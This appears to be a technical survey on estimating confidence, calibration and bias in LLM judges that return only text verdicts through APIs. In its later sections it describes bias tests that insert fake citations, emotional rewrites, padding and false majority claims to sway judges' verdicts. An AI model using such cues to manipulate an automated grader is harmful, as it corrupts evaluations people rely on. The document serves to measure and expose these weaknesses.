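# Measuring uncertainty and bias in LLM judges when only API outputs are available

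## LLM judges and what an API shows of them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models, and researchers use the judge to find out which of those models does better. The judge's verdict is the label, choice or score it returns. Most researchers reach a judge through an API, which lets their program send a prompt to a company's servers and receive text back. The text contains the verdict but usually no information about how likely a different verdict was.

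Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges spread because older ways of grading text have limits. Human raters can apply subtle criteria but cannot read millions of answers. Automatic measures such as BLEU scale easily, but BLEU counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, and many questions have no single reference answer. An LLM judge follows instructions in ordinary language, so a researcher can grade something else just by rewriting the instructions. LLM judges can still be expensive. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, at about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, even at a low reasoning setting.

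### Pairs and single answers

In pairwise judging, the model reads a question and two answers and picks one of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used a typical prompt for this, taken from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. The prompt lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy. It also tells the judge to ignore the assistants' names and the order and length of the answers, both of which had swayed earlier judges. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation and ended with a verdict.

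In single-answer judging, the judge evaluates one answer without comparing it to another. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, review several forms of it. The judge may give a number, answer yes or no, or choose among "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct", which the researcher converts to 0, 0.5 and 1. Some single-answer judges also receive material to help them assess the answer. Li and colleagues supplied evidence to check it against in one task and a trusted reference answer in another.

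The format decides which biases are possible. A judge can favour whichever answer comes first only if there are two of them.

### How a model produces a verdict

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write it in this way, apart from small differences in notation:

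p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its token probability, and T is the temperature, which some APIs let the user set. The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a judge answers with a single token, A or B, and the logit of A is higher by 1. At temperature 1, the formula gives A a probability of 73% and B 27%, so the judge returns B in about one call in four. At temperature 0.5, A's probability is 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%, and the judge returns A almost every time. The logits are the same in each case. A low temperature makes the verdicts steadier, but it also removes the variation a researcher would need to estimate the 73%.

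An API can return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. They sent up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each, to 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one company). On 78% of the endpoints, they found at least one prompt whose output began differently from one call to the next. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, and they attribute the ones they found to rounding and to small run-to-run differences in the servers' computations.

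Most judges now write some reasoning before the verdict, and this changes what a token probability means. The model first samples a line of reasoning, r, and then samples a verdict that depends on it. The overall chance of the verdict A is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(A) = Σ_r P(r) × P(A given r)

Suppose a judge's reasoning favours A in half of its runs and B in the other half, and its verdict agrees with the reasoning 99% of the time. In each run, the token for the favoured verdict then has a probability of about 99%, but over many runs the judge picks A only half the time. The token probability would make the judge look almost certain because it is calculated after the reasoning has already favoured A or B.

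### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a researcher sees only the verdict. At the next, they also see written reasoning, either because the prompt asked for an explanation or because the API returns the text the model produced before answering. Some APIs omit that text, as Chauvin and colleagues found with two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Both levels count here as verdict-only access, meaning access to the judge's text but not to its token probabilities or weights. A statement such as "I am 80% sure" is part of that text, and the 80% need not match any probability inside the model.

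The third level adds the probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs give these as logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. For example, the logprob of −0.1 in a sample entry in OpenRouter's *OpenResponsesLogProbs* corresponds to a probability of about 90%. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for such interfaces, the top_logprobs setting determines how many of the most likely tokens the API returns at each position. If B is not among the tokens returned, the researcher knows only that its probability was lower than that of the last token on the list.

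At the fourth level, the researcher has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and can run it and read every probability. Papers name these levels inconsistently. Chauvin and colleagues call access to logprobs "grey-box" and reserve "white-box" for access to the weights, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan call any method that uses token probabilities "white-box".

### What the main APIs return

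For OpenAI's models, whether a request can include temperature and logprobs depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can include them only when the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they never accept either. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for Astra at its release on 3 September. The entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, mentions neither temperature nor logprobs.

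| Judge | Temperature | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted | Not returned |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | Accepted | Returned, up to 20 tokens per position |
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own machine | Any value | Every token |

A researcher can get the logprobs in the second row by switching off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning, but those logprobs don't directly measure the model's uncertainty when it reasons.

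The restriction on logprobs came with reasoning models, but it varied between them. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirmed that a request for the top 20 logprobs from GPT-4.1 nano worked. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that models in the GPT-5 series returned an error stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

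Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting in steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, it let developers set either temperature or top_p, a related sampling control, but not both. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 and then Claude Sonnet 5 dropped both settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the old settings "will be ignored", so a script written for an earlier Claude model may still request temperature 0 and get ordinary sampling without an error. Anthropic's API did not offer logprobs for earlier generations of Claude.

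The evidence on Google is older and covers only the endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface, not Google's own interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through this endpoint, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the endpoint did not support them yet.

Whether an open-weight model's API returns logprobs depends largely on who hosts the model. OpenRouter's interface has a field for logprobs, but Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public endpoints return them. Users can avoid this limit by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, as Li and colleagues did for two Qwen models that were missing from the hosting service they used. However, this requires suitable hardware, and the strongest judges are not open-weight.

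OpenAI does not explain its rule for withholding probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a forum user guessed that OpenAI gave up on logprobs because it was already having to disguise some of them, such as those of special tokens. Companies may also return only text to keep the workings of their models private, since logprobs disclose much more about a model than its text does. For example, to detect small changes to a model from text alone, Chauvin and colleagues first had to find prompts on which two tokens tie, whereas methods that read logprobs need no such ties. This privacy motive is an inference from what logprobs contain, and OpenAI's guide does not confirm it.

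The model behind an API can also change while the name in the request stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight of them. The hosting company Together AI explained one of these changes in its change log. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. So a researcher who compares this month's verdicts with last month's may be comparing two different judges.

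### Typed decision models

Since autumn 2026, companies have been selling typed decision models, which take a question with a fixed set of allowed answers and return a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who complains of a double charge. The support system only has to decide which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund, and none of these decisions requires generated text.

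Jev, from TypeSafe, is the model researchers have studied most as a judge. According to Li and colleagues, it takes three types of question: a choice question returns a probability for every label, a yes/no question returns the probability of yes, and a score question returns probabilities over the ordered levels of a rubric. They report that Jev costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less than GPT-6 Astra, and has a median response time of 0.15 seconds.

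OpenAI released its own Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna, in beta on 6 October 2026 and generally on 22 October. It has the same three question types, but the news report *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) mentions a probability only for the yes/no type and says that a choice "selects" one of the options. In a yes/no example from *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), the model returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. A researcher who wants a probability for a pairwise verdict could therefore ask a yes/no question about whether answer A is better than answer B. Google followed in November with Gemini Decision 1, which also accepts images and audio, according to *The Gemini Decisions API Scores Options Instead of Writing Text* (2026).

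Most typed decision models are built on ordinary LLMs. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight that OpenRouter offered in early October, and five were Qwen models trained further to score options. Perplexity's Decider, for instance, is Qwen3.8-27B with a component that outputs probabilities in place of the one that outputs text.

These models do not solve the problem of verdict-only access. Their probabilities describe their own verdicts and give no direct information about those of GPT-6 Astra or Claude. They also cannot always replace such judges. Li and colleagues found that Jev came close to GPT-6 Astra on tasks where the verdict can be read off the text, but trailed it by 7 to 28 percentage points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work the verdict out. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found some bias in all of them.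 For hard grading, then, a researcher will often want a reasoning judge, and many of the best reasoning judges return only text.

Suppose such a researcher adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers. The citation is a cue, a change that should not affect the verdict. If it lowers the judge's chance of picking the better answer from 95% to 60%, the judge has become much less reliable on this item. But the better answer is still the more likely pick, so one call before the change and one after may well return the same verdict. What can such verdicts show about a judge's confidence and biases, and how many are needed?

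## What a judge's confidence can mean

Researchers use the word "confidence" for four different quantities, and a judge's verdicts are better evidence for some of them than for others. Suppose a judge compares answers A and B, writes a paragraph of reasoning, picks A and reports 90% confidence.

- The token probability is the probability the model gave the token "A" when it wrote its verdict, with its own reasoning already in the text before it. Here it might be 99.9%.
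- The verdict propensity is the chance that the judge picks A if the researcher sends exactly the same prompt again. It might be 60%.
- The stated confidence is the 90% that the judge wrote.
- The chance of being right is the share of verdicts like this one that are correct. It might be 70%, and a researcher can find it only with pairs whose better answer is already known.

None of these numbers determines the others. For example, a judge that has learned a false fact about chemistry may pick the wrong answer every time, which is a propensity of 100%, and write that it is certain.

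### Token probability and propensity

If a judge writes its verdict first, the verdict's token probability equals the judge's propensity to give that verdict when the server samples at temperature 1 from the full list of tokens. At temperature 0, a token probability of 73% corresponds to a propensity close to 100%.

This rounding can also change a judge's average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a model whose chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Its average score should be 67%, but at temperature 0 every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises the average to 75%. A judge's propensity therefore depends on its settings, such as temperature.

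For a judge that reasons first, the propensity of A is the overall chance P(A) from the previous section, summed over all the reasoning the judge might write. Take the fake citation again. Suppose 95% of the judge's reasoning texts favour the better answer, A, without the citation, and 60% favour it with the citation. The judge then writes the verdict its reasoning favours with a probability of 0.999. With the citation, the propensity of A is

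0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.5998

or about 60%. Without the citation, the same sum gives about 95%. But in almost every single run, with or without the citation, the verdict token has a probability of 0.999. A researcher who compared only these probabilities would conclude that the citation had no effect.

Averaging over several runs solves this problem only if the researcher averages the probability of A in every run, including the 0.001 from runs whose reasoning favoured B. That average approaches 0.5998, while the average probability of the verdict the judge wrote stays near 1. But averaging the probability of A is hardly better than counting how often the judge picked A, since it removes less than half a percent of the variance between runs.

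### Reasoning makes the verdict token look certain

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* by comparing judges that gave a short explanation before the verdict with judges that gave the verdict alone. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for judges, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the possible verdicts averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They think the spread shrinks because the judge commits to one line of reasoning.

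Reasoning judges' verdicts can still vary from run to run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each of 50 pairs ten times at temperature 0, its verdicts were inconsistent on ten of the pairs.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tried to use token probabilities to find a judge's second choice. The judges checked claims against evidence and returned one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. They often answered "supported" or "refuted" on claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" was a close second.

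Xu first asked for a single letter. The next most likely tokens at that position were punctuation marks and fragments of text, while the other three verdict letters had logprobs between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion. Xu then returned to the original format, in which the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, writes its reasoning before its verdict. Over 279 responses, the verdict's median probability was 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens.

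Xu concludes that the verdict token only copies a decision already made in the reasoning. If so, a missing second choice does not show that the judge never considered it. Results from two other judges fit this reading. Xu gave them the same claims and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. These judges could often recognise the conflict when asked, but this doesn't prove that they recognised it while reaching their verdicts.

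Reasoning can also raise the token probability of a wrong answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, and a model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its probability for 3 rose as the reasoning settled on that answer, and ended higher than without reasoning. Across several models and datasets, reasoning made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where it made the answers more accurate. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good guide to whether an answer was right. The models were not judges, but they wrote their answer after their reasoning, as a judge does when it reasons before giving a verdict.

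### Forcing the verdict to come first

Asking for the verdict alone and reading the probabilities of the two labels at the first position can mislead, because the model may have been about to write something else. Suppose its first token would be "To" with a probability of 97%, X with 2% and Y with 1%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes a label's raw probability from its share of the labels' total probability. X has a raw probability of 2% but a share of 67%. The share looks like a moderate preference for X, although the judge would almost always have started a sentence instead of giving a label.

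*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how this affects estimates of position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The study used five small open-weight judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and three sizes of Qwen3. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, with a prompt that asked for exactly one character. The researchers obtained the verdict in two ways. For the forced reading, they took whichever label had the higher logit at the first output position. They also let the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and extracted the verdict from the text.

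The two methods differed on pairs where the judge would not have begun with a label in both orders. There were 924 such pairs with enough data to analyse, all from Qwen3 judges. When the two answers swapped places, the forced reading switched to the other answer on 89.7% of these pairs, while the written verdict did so on 47.5%. Of the 829 pairs where the forced reading switched, it chose the first position both times on 827. The forced reading therefore made the judges look far more biased than their written verdicts were, and it overstated the bias in every condition where the two methods differed.

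A researcher who checked only accuracy would probably have missed this, because the two methods' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. A judge that always picks the first response is right exactly half the time when it sees each pair in both orders. The written verdicts were also close to chance on these difficult pairs.

Even when a judge begins with a label, its final verdict may differ. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's first token contradicted its final verdict on 5.5% of the pairs they checked, typically because the judge opened with one label and then gave reasoning that led to another. Llama-3.1-8B never did this in 300 pairs.

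How often a judge begins its answer with a label also depends on details of the prompt and on the task. On one set of technical questions, Qwen3-8B began with a label for 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2. On a set of short instruction-following tasks, it did so for 100% of pairs. Researchers using first-token probabilities should therefore check that a label is the most likely first token for their exact prompt and task. Larger judges may follow the one-character instruction more reliably, but Villuri and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

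### How often the judge is right

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct. The confidence may be a token probability, the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict, or a number that the judge wrote.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the n verdicts into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, give the formula as

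ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Lower is better. The result depends on the width of the bins, partly because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin can cancel out.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

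Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), depends only on how the confidences are ordered. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as one half. Random confidences give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The three measures can disagree. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right:

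| Confidence attached to the verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 50 (45 right), 0.5 on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The confidence in the second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 30 errors. The third row has the same ECE, and its confidence also shows where most of the errors are.

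A propensity need not be calibrated either. Radharapu and colleagues ran reasoning judges ten times on each pair in JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with known correct answers, and took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the judge's confidence. A Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.198 and was right more often than its confidence implied. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, which its developers had trained specifically for judging, had an ECE of 0.182 and was right less often than its confidence implied. So a researcher cannot take 80% agreement to mean an 80% chance of being right, or even a chance of at least 80%.

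Good calibration on one kind of item may not carry over to another. Xu averaged the stated confidence of three judges and found the average well calibrated on 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way, with an ECE of 0.07. When the same panel wrongly took a side on 28 claims with conflicting evidence, its confidence averaged 0.90, close to the 0.93 it averaged when it took a side correctly. No threshold that Xu tried would have removed the errors without also removing many correct verdicts.

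An answer's token probability also depends on the prompt that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers to factual questions from five open-weight models, together with each model's stated confidence. They then kept the answers fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token probability or the stated confidence looked better calibrated. A claim that logprobs are better or worse calibrated than a judge's stated confidence therefore means little unless the researcher reports the exact prompt.

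If an API returns logprobs for the reasoning as well as the verdict, the reasoning logprobs may be worth using too. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower ECE on mathematical questions when it combined probabilities from the whole text instead of using only those from the answer, although some differences were within the margin of error.

### What a single verdict throws away

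For judges that answer directly, there is a strong case for reading probabilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with YES or NO. Their score for each solution is

p(YES) = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where each P adds up the tokens that spell that verdict. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the verdict has only two values. They call the verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability, because it puts a solution at 0.51 in the same class as one at 0.99.

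Across three models and two sets of problems, AUROC was much lower for the verdicts (0.52 to 0.70) than for the probabilities (0.70 to 0.87). The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school problems, where AUROC was 0.58 for the verdicts and 0.87 for the probabilities.

Most of these probabilities were also extreme, with 68% to 96% of them within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problems. But they still differed enough to put the solutions in a useful order. Of the 1,319 solutions from Qwen2.5 in the example above, 1,260 had such an extreme score, but there were 137 different scores in all, and at most 58 solutions had exactly the same score. Using only the 20 most likely tokens, as a commercial API would return them, changed AUROC by less than 0.0001. Gulati and Wunder tested the order of the scores and not their calibration, so a p(YES) of 0.99 need not mean a 99% chance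 that the solution is right.

Repeated sampling cannot easily measure such small differences. To tell a propensity of 99% from one of 99.99%, a researcher needs enough calls to see verdicts that occur once in 100 calls and once in 10,000.

Direct probabilities also reduce noise. Miller calculates that if the questions' difficulty is evenly distributed, reading the probability of the correct answer once per question, instead of sampling one answer, removes two thirds of the variance in the average score. Direct probabilities can also show which verdicts are unstable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent the same items to the typed decision model Jev five times. On one set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

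These results are compatible with Xu's because the judges worked differently. Gulati and Wunder read the probability at the point where the judge decided, whereas Xu read it after the judge's reasoning had determined the verdict. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested a judge that wrote its analysis first and found verdict probabilities above 0.999 on at least 99.4% of public test samples, but logprobs still worked well on some of their company's own tasks. In general, the more a judge works out before its verdict, the less the probability of the verdict token indicates what the judge would decide in another run.

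### Which quantity a research question needs

| Research question | Quantity needed | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cue make a reasoning judge more likely to pick B? | Propensity with and without the cue | Repeated verdicts |
| Does a cue move a judge that answers directly? | Token probability with and without the cue | Logprobs, or many repeated verdicts |
| Would the same evaluation come out differently tomorrow? | Propensity | Repeated verdicts |
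| Which verdicts should a person check first? | Any confidence with a high AUROC | A sample of items with known answers, to test the ranking |
| How many of the verdicts are wrong? | Chance of being right | A sample of items with known answers |
| Can a user trust the percentage a judge writes? | Stated confidence and the chance of being right | The judge's text and items with known answers |

Whether the fake citation moves the judge is a question about propensity. A researcher can answer it by asking the same question many times, with and without the citation, to estimate how often the judge picks each answer. This requires neither calibrated confidence nor knowing which answer is better. The researcher does need known answers to say whether the citation makes the judge less accurate. A cue is still a bias even if it raises the judge's accuracy on a particular set of items by pushing it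 towards answers that happen to be right.

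## Shifts in confidence that leave the verdict unchanged

A hidden shift is a change in a judge's verdict propensity or token probability that leaves its most likely verdict the same. For example, a fake citation might lower the judge's chance of picking the better answer from 95% to 60%. A researcher who asks once without the citation and once with it would still get the same verdict both times in 59% of cases (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40), and the citation would seem to have had no effect.

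Bias tests that count changed verdicts miss such shifts. One example is CALM, the benchmark whose judge prompt appeared earlier. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to test six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, for 12 biases at temperature 0.7. For most of the biases, a judge compared two answers, then compared them again with an added cue, such as a fake citation. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. When the two answers swapped places, for example, ChatGPT kept 57% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 kept 83%. But an unchanged verdict counts as robust whether the judge's probability for its chosen answer fell from 95% to 94% or to 51%.

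Ye and colleagues also found that cues had more effect on questions from user-preference data than on mathematics and science questions. They suggested that the answers to the preference questions differ less in quality, so a cue has a smaller gap to overcome.

### The threshold model

Take a judge that answers directly with A or B, and let p be its probability of A at temperature 1. The log-odds of A are

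ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is also the logit of A minus the logit of B. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 mean 88%, and negative log-odds mean that the judge prefers B. A cue changes ℓ to ℓ + Δ. The fake citation above lowers ℓ from 2.94 to 0.41, so its Δ is about −2.5.

The same Δ changes a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. A Δ of −0.3 lowers a probability of 50% to 43%, but lowers one of 99% only to 98.7%.

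At temperature 0, the judge returns A whenever ℓ is above zero, so a cue changes the verdict only if it moves ℓ across zero. With Δ = −0.3, this happens only on items with ℓ between 0 and 0.3, where the judge's probability of A was between 50% and 57%. If f(0) is the density of items near zero, meaning the share of items per unit of log-odds, then

share of flips ≈ |Δ| × f(0)

At temperature 1, each verdict is a random draw. Suppose a researcher asks about each of n items once without the cue and once with it. Let y_i be 1 if the judge picks A on item i without the cue and 0 if it picks B, and let y′_i be the same for the prompt with the cue. The verdict shift is

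(1/n) Σ_i (y′_i − y_i)

The expected value of y_i is the propensity p_i, and the expected value of y′_i is the new propensity p′_i. The verdict shift is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average change in propensity (the average of p′_i − p_i), even with a single draw per item. One draw gives little information about its own item, but the random errors average out over many items.

Two examples with Δ = −0.3 show when the temperature matters.

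- The items' log-odds range evenly from −5 to 5, so the density is 0.1 everywhere. At temperature 0, 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the verdicts change from A to B. At temperature 1, the share of A verdicts also falls by about 3 percentage points, although this fall comes from small changes on many items.
- Every item has ℓ = 2. At temperature 0, no verdict changes, because 1.7 is still above zero. At temperature 1, the propensity of A falls from 88.1% to 84.6% on every item, so the expected verdict shift is −3.5 points.

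The researcher needs many items to distinguish the −3.5-point shift from noise. With 500 items, the standard error of the verdict shift in the second example is 2.2 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,400 items.

### Other temperatures

For a judge that answers directly, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds ℓ by T. The propensity of A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ/T)), so the same Δ produces a different verdict shift at different temperatures. The table gives the expected shift in percentage points for Δ = −0.3.

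| Temperature | Every item at ℓ = 0.15 | Every item at ℓ = 2 | Items spread evenly from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.5 | −14.9 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 0.7 | −10.7 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −7.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 |

A low temperature exaggerates shifts on close items and shrinks them on items where the judge is confident. If the items cover the whole range evenly, the two distortions cancel out. A researcher who knows only the average verdict shift cannot correct for the temperature, because the correction depends on where the items lie in that range.

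The top_p setting can hide shifts too. It keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach a chosen total probability. At temperature 1 and a top_p of 0.95, a judge whose probability of A falls from 99% to 96% still returns A every time, because A alone exceeds the 95% threshold.

The formula with ℓ/T does not apply to judges that reason first, because the temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. At temperature 0, such a judge follows a single line of reasoning, which may not be typical of its reasoning at temperature 1. A cue that changes an early word could flip the verdict even if the judge would pick A in 90% of sampled runs. For these judges, the verdict shift is still an unbiased estimate of the average change in propensity at the settings the researcher used. The same is true for models such as GPT-6 Astra that do not accept a temperature, whose verdicts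 are sampled at the setting the company chose. Sampled verdicts are better than temperature-0 verdicts for detecting hidden shifts.

### How often typed decision models shift without flipping

Hidden shifts are more common with some judges and cues than with others. The best evidence comes from typed decision models, because they return a probability with every verdict. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's 12 bias tests on eight of these models. They left out the other three tests, which concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, because typed decision models write neither.

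The experiment used two sets of answer pairs. The first has 533 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, one clearer than the other. The second has 439 user questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Seven LLM judges each received these 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 prompts with a cue once. Two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had been among CALM's judges in 2024, and the other five were models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

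CALM's data always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in only half of the items. They also added three tests, two of which put fake citations and padding on the better answer as well as the worse one. In the threshold model, if a judge distrusts citations, adding one to the worse answer moves the judge further towards the better answer. A correct verdict then moves away from the threshold and cannot flip, so a test that adds citations only to the worse answer makes the judge look robust.

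A result counted as a bias only if the cue clearly changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than resending the same prompt did. The table leaves out a test in which the cue broke the better answer's reasoning, because the verdict should change in that case.

| Cue | Typed decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges with a bias (of 5) | Unchanged verdicts of typed decision models whose probability moved by more than 0.10 |
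|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 8 | 5 | 27–32% |
| Swapped order | 8 | 0 | 27–32% |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 | 27–32% |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 | 27–32% |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 | 27–32% |
| Names of well-known and weaker models | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 5 | 21% |
| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 12% |
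| Note on an assistant's identity | 1 | 0 | 7–9% |
| Note on an assistant's favourite food | 0 | 1 | 7–9% |
| Note that an assistant is a software engineer | 0 | 0 | 7–9% |

Emotional tone had the largest effect on verdicts. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 LLM judge's fell from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same tones changed almost no verdicts, so testing only the worse answer would have missed the effect.

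The median typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of all prompts under each of four cues: a citation on the worse answer, a swapped order, a claimed majority and an emotional tone. The verdict flipped about as often, so counting only flips misses about half of the prompts on which these cues made a sizeable difference.

Most of these movements are too large to be noise. When the researchers sent a prompt twice without a cue, the median model's probability changed by only 0.003 on average. Solar Decide is an exception, with an average change of about 0.10. The movements also tended to go in a consistent direction. Claiming that 60% of people supported an answer raised the median model's probability for that answer by 0.06, and claiming 90% raised it by 0.13. Adding a fake citation to an answer lowered that answer's probability, by 0.12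 for the worse answer and 0.17 for the better one.

Some of this distrust may be reasonable. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, such as one in which Nelson Mandela commented in 1994 on a quiz answer about a bird leaving its nest. A judge may be right to mark down an answer with such a citation. The study did not test real citations. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a good reason to mark those answers down. Neither problem applies to the swapped order, because the answers stayed the same.

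### Close calls flip more often

Under the threshold model, most flips should occur where the judge was already unsure, which is largely what Lukassen and colleagues found. Cues other than emotional tone and citations on the better answer flipped 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In their statistical model of all the flips, each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip. Lukassen and colleagues note that the same pattern appears in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where swapping the positions of the two answers flipped 46% of Jev's verdicts below 0.6 but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

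By contrast, an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer can flip even a confident verdict. A cue has to move the log-odds by more than 2.2 to flip a verdict with a probability above 0.9. An emotional tone did so for about half of these verdicts, and a citation for 14%. A high probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a verdict would survive a cue, and neither does good calibration. Some of the better-calibrated models were among the more biased, and calibration and bias had no stable relationship across the eight models. This is not surprising, since the researchers measured calibration on prompts without cues, which doesn't show how far a cue moves the probability.

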